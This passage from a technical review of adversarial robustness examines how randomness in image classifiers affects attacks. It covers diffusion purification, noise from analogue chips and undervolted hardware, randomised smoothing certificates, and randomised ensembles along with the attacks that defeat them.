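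Kassis and colleagues also report a drop from 56.25% to 30.86% under a rule that counts one mistake in 20 purifications as a successful attack. They attribute this rule to Liu and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues describe using the 20 purifications to choose the most effective altered image. If the two studies counted differently, better gradients account for only part of the drop.

### Where robust accuracy now stands

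For a single purification, the stronger evaluations of DiffPure agree fairly closely. Lee and Kim measured 46.84%, Liu and colleagues 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 draws, and Kassis and colleagues 48.05%. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients and many draws and found 45.83%. These figures are upper bounds, but well above the classifier's 0% without purification.

Ordinary adversarial training does better without any randomness. In Lee and Kim's tests, an adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD. Adding purification made some adversarially trained networks less robust. For one larger classifier, it lowered robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

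Purification also fares much worse against attacks that aren't bound by the usual limit on the change to each pixel value. Kassis and colleagues designed a low-frequency attack that instead limits a measure of visible difference. It alters neighbouring pixels together, which makes the pattern harder for noise to hide. The attack averaged 128 draws per step and reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a vote over 128 purified copies.

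*TARO* (2026) repeated this attack with 20 draws per step and found 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers. Its own defence and a related one stayed substantially more accurate, but its developers ran these tests themselves and used far fewer draws than Kassis and colleagues had.

The low-frequency results show that an attacker can find one change that works on most draws despite the standard purifiers' randomness. Such changes may be rarer at 8/255, as the disagreement between draws in Liu and colleagues' 128-pattern test suggests. Gradient noise slows attacks on these defences, but incorrect gradients explain more of the robustness that the early evaluations reported.

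### Noise that the hardware adds

Some computer chips have randomness that the defender did not add. An analogue in-memory computing chip stores each network weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Voltages applied to a grid of cells produce currents that add up to the weighted sums a layer needs, so the chip does not have to move the weights to a separate processor. But the cells are imprecise. Some errors arise when the chip stores the weights and then stay the same, while others change each time it reads them.

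Only errors that change between readings create gradient variance. Lasting errors turn the network into a slightly different deterministic network, so an attack computed on a software copy may fail on the chip even if the chip's gradients have no noise.

Lammie and colleagues (2025), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran an image classifier on a chip with phase-change memory cells. The chip made the classifier more robust to several kinds of attack, and some of the benefit remained when the attacker had full access to the hardware. They attribute the added robustness to a combination of noise that persists and noise that changes, and find that both the type and the size of the noise matter.

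Lasting noise provides some of the protection, so gradient variance can't be the whole explanation. The protection that remains when the attacker has the chip could come from noisy gradients, but the noise also changes the chip's predictions. A good test would compare lasting and changing noise of the same average size, and let the attacker average many readings of the chip before each step.

Lowering a processor's voltage also causes random errors. Earlier defences used such errors while the network was classifying images, usually by simulating them in software. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, instead lowered the voltage of a real graphics processor during training and restored it before testing. The resulting networks were more robust to PGD than those trained at normal voltage, with or without adversarial training, and the processor used 34% to 39% less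 power.

The errors mostly affected the least significant digits of each number. When Omidi and colleagues lowered the voltage for an already trained network, its accuracy hardly changed, so this processor would probably add too little noise to protect a network at inference. They suggest that errors during training act as regularisation, making the network less sensitive to small changes. Gradient variance across draws can't explain the improvement, because the finished network runs at normal voltage and gives the same gradient every time.

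## Can randomness give robustness that no better attack removes?

Better attacks have removed much of the robustness that random defences first seemed to have. But if no allowed change makes a network misclassify an image, no attack can succeed, however good its gradients are. Randomness can help a defender get this protection by taking a majority vote over the network's answers on many noisy copies of the image. If no single allowed change fools every network in a set, choosing among them at random gives partial protection that better attacks can't remove.

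### A vote that comes with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing takes this kind of vote, with Gaussian noise added to each copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the result. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the winning class gets a share of at least $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. Then no change with an $L_2$ length below

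$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Gaussian function $\Phi$ used earlier. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28, so the certified radius $R$ is about 0.64 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The proof looks for the classifier that would be easiest to attack. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud correctly, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with 10% of the cloud beyond it. After the shift, its share of correct votes is

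$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers this share from 90% to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. The share falls no lower for any other classifier that starts at 90%. The radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from $p$ alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond it.

This argument does not depend on gradient variance. The theorem holds for any underlying classifier, even a random one. Adding the sine term from the earlier example would make the classifier's gradients extremely noisy but would usually barely change $p$ or $R$.

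Smoothing does limit the slope of the vote share, and this limit remains even after an attacker has averaged away all the noise. Cohen and colleagues mention a more general result, that $\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. At $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the vote share therefore falls at a rate of at most 0.35 per unit. Even an attacker with the exact gradient can't change the winner within the certified radius.

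The randomness here is mainly a way to estimate the vote, since a vote over all possible noise would give the same answer every time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a defender can draw a set of noise patterns once, reuse them for every image, and get a deterministic classifier with a closely related error rate under attack. This fits the frozen-seed tests by Lucas and colleagues, in which the frozen and random versions matched once there were about five copies.

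### What the guarantee costs

A larger certified radius usually needs more noise, which makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the share of images that the vote classifies correctly with a guarantee reaching at least the stated radius:

| Certified $L_2$ radius | Standard deviation of noise | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
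|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small compared with the $L_\infty$ limits in most of the attacks described so far. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 12.

Certification is also slow, because nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower estimate of $p$, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and trains a second network to predict the votes instead. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the estimate of $p$ stays below 1, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$.

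Predicting a label without certifying it takes far less computation. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure returned no label for 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie. This would not change which label wins, but it might often stop the system from returning one.

Papers on newer methods report much higher certified accuracy under a different distance, $L_1$. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at an $L_1$ radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier smoothing method in its comparison. The $L_1$ distance adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, so a radius of 3 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only a quarter of a brightness step. The new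 method follows the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its figures depend on how well that approximation fits. These results are not directly comparable with the $L_2$ guarantees of Cohen and colleagues.

### Two networks that no single change can fool

Choosing secretly at random between two networks gives protection when an attacker can fool either one but no single change to the image fools both. Each network alone has zero robust accuracy on such an image, while a random choice between them has at least 50%. An attacker with exact gradients and unlimited computing time cannot remove this protection, although repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds.

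Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this a matching-pennies configuration, after a game in which two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. It forces the two networks' gradients to disagree. Take two linear classifiers whose boundaries both lie a distance $d$ from the image, and let $\theta$ be the angle between their loss gradients. The shortest change that crosses both boundaries points halfway between the gradients and has length

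$$\frac{d}{\cos(\theta/2)}.$$

Random choice protects the image only if this length exceeds the attacker's limit. With a limit of 1, the gradients must be at least 74° apart if the boundaries are 0.8 away, and at least 120° apart if the boundaries are 0.5 away. The gradients of such a pair would therefore have a wide spread and a low mean resultant length.

The spread in gradients accompanies the protection but doesn't cause it. If the two networks' gradients stay at right angles and only the boundaries move, the protection can disappear. With the boundaries at a distance of 0.8, fooling both networks takes a change of length 1.13, which is over the limit, so random choice keeps 50% accuracy. At a distance of 0.5, a change of length 0.71 fools both, and accuracy falls to zero.

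Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an extreme example that uses every linear classifier whose boundary lies exactly at the attacker's limit from the image, one for each direction. The attacker can fool each classifier with exactly one change, which fools none of the others. An attack can therefore always succeed against a single classifier, but almost never against a random choice among them. But this protection can be fragile. In two dimensions, raising the attacker's limit by 10% lets a single change fool about 14% of the classifiers.

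Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that any mixture's adversarial risk equals its members' average adversarial risk minus the average "matching penny gap". The gap for an image is the share of members that the attacker can fool using a separate change for each, minus the largest share that a single change can fool. A mixture therefore beats its best member only if its average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. The result also applies to random switching, where each path is a member.

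With two networks the rule is simpler. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their adversarial risks, and let $c$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but not both at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that mixing helps exactly when $c$ is larger than $|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. The best mixture is then always half and half, with a risk of

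$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1+\eta_2-c).$$

For example, if both networks have a risk of 50% and $c$ is 20%, mixing lowers the risk to 40%. When mixing doesn't lower the risk, the defender should use the better network alone. In practice $c$ tends to be small, because adversarial examples for one network often fool another.

### Does the best classifier have to be random?

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat the problem as a game between a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who chooses how to change each image. Assuming two classes and a small penalty on the attacker for changing images, they prove that for any pair of fixed choices, one side can gain by switching.

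The best attack moves images just inside the boundary of one class across it, leaving no images of that class in the strip they came from. The attack also moves images of the other class into that strip, so the defender gains by labeling the strip as the other class. The attacker then has a reason to change the attack.

Pinot and colleagues also prove that a defender can improve on any fixed classifier by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, between that classifier and the best response to the optimal attack against it. In their small example, the attacker succeeds on eight points against the original classifier, seven after adversarial training, and an average of 6.5 against a random mixture.

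This result depends on the penalty, because without it a stable pair of fixed choices can exist. The theorem also considers only attacks that are not random. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) lets both sides randomise and proves that a stable pair of strategies then exists.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show, by contrast, that with two classes and an attacker who faces no penalty, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a random one. Let $h(x)$ be the share of draws that give image $x$ the label 1. Each threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that outputs 1 whenever $h(x)$ exceeds $\alpha$.

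For an image whose correct label is 0, let $M$ be the highest value of $h$ that the attacker can reach. The random classifier is wrong with probability $M$. A fixed classifier is wrong if its threshold is below $M$, and a share $M$ of all thresholds are. The same reasoning works for images labelled 1. For the usual kinds of random network, the random classifier's risk is therefore the average risk of the fixed ones, and at least one of them has a risk no higher than that average.

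For a defence that adds noise to the input, the fixed classifier is randomised smoothing with an adjustable threshold. With two classes, a vote over noisy copies can therefore be at least as robust as a prediction from one noisy copy. But the vote takes more computation, because the defender must run the network many times.

The result fails with three or more classes. One counterexample has three images from different classes, each one unit from the other two, and an attacker who can move an image by up to 0.55 units. The attacker can move any two of the images to a common point, but not all three. A fixed classifier has to give each common point a single label, and an image is safe only if both of its common points carry its label, so at most one of the three images can be safe. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each common point is right half the time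 on every image, so randomness raises robust accuracy from 33% to 50%.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct several such datasets, on which randomness significantly lowers the best possible risk. They also identify three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help. Their analysis covers datasets made of separate points, so it does not establish whether real image datasets offer a comparable gain.

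### Attacks on trained mixtures

Mixtures that achieve these gains have proved difficult to train. Pinot and colleagues trained one network on adversarial examples in the usual way and a second on adversarial examples made for the first. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the mixture had 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for the first network alone. They computed the gradient of the expected loss exactly, but noted that their method had no certificate.

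The theory for two networks shows that 55% was too high. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker can fool the second network on every image, so its risk is 100%. They prove that a mixture's risk is at least half the larger of the two risks or the whole of the smaller one, whichever is less. Here those values are 50% and at least 58%, so the mixture's risk is at least 50% and its true robust accuracy can't exceed 50%.

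Dbouk and Shanbhag had already broken this kind of mixture in 2022 with the attack that takes the networks one at a time. On CIFAR-10, it left every mixture they tested, across five network designs, less robust than the adversarially trained network alone. The same happened on street-view house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet:

| Dataset | Limit | Single network under PGD | Mixture under PGD | Mixture under the new attack |
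|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

When they varied the mixing proportions, the defender did best by always using the adversarially trained network, which removes the randomness altogether.

For linear classifiers, they prove that PGD on the expected loss behaves like PGD on a substitute classifier that blends the members' weights, even though the defender may never use a classifier like it. In an earlier example, PGD moved between two boundaries and crossed neither. PGD can also miss a change that fools every member, because the expected loss is higher when one network makes a very large error than when both make small ones.

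Suppose the attacker chooses a change $(a, b)$ of length at most 1. The correct class leads by $3 - 10a$ in network A and by $8 - 10b$ in network B. The change $(0.4, 0.9)$ makes both networks wrong by a small margin, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.31 in each. The change $(1, 0)$ makes only network A wrong, but its loss there is 7.0, so the average loss is 3.5. An attack that maximises the expected loss therefore selects the second change over the first, which gives a measured robust accuracy of 50% when the true figure is zero. Better gradient estimates would only make the attack select the second change more reliably.

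For mixtures of two-class linear networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack always finds a change to the input that fools at least one member, if such a change exists and every member classifies the original input correctly. It does not always find the change that fools the most members, so the true robust accuracy of these mixtures may be even lower than the accuracy measured with this attack.

Their 2023 paper proposes a better way to train mixtures by adding networks one after another. It reports robustness similar to that of adversarial training and of ordinary ensembles that run every member, with a fraction of the computation. The main advantage over those methods is therefore that predictions take less computation, since the defender runs only one small network at a time.
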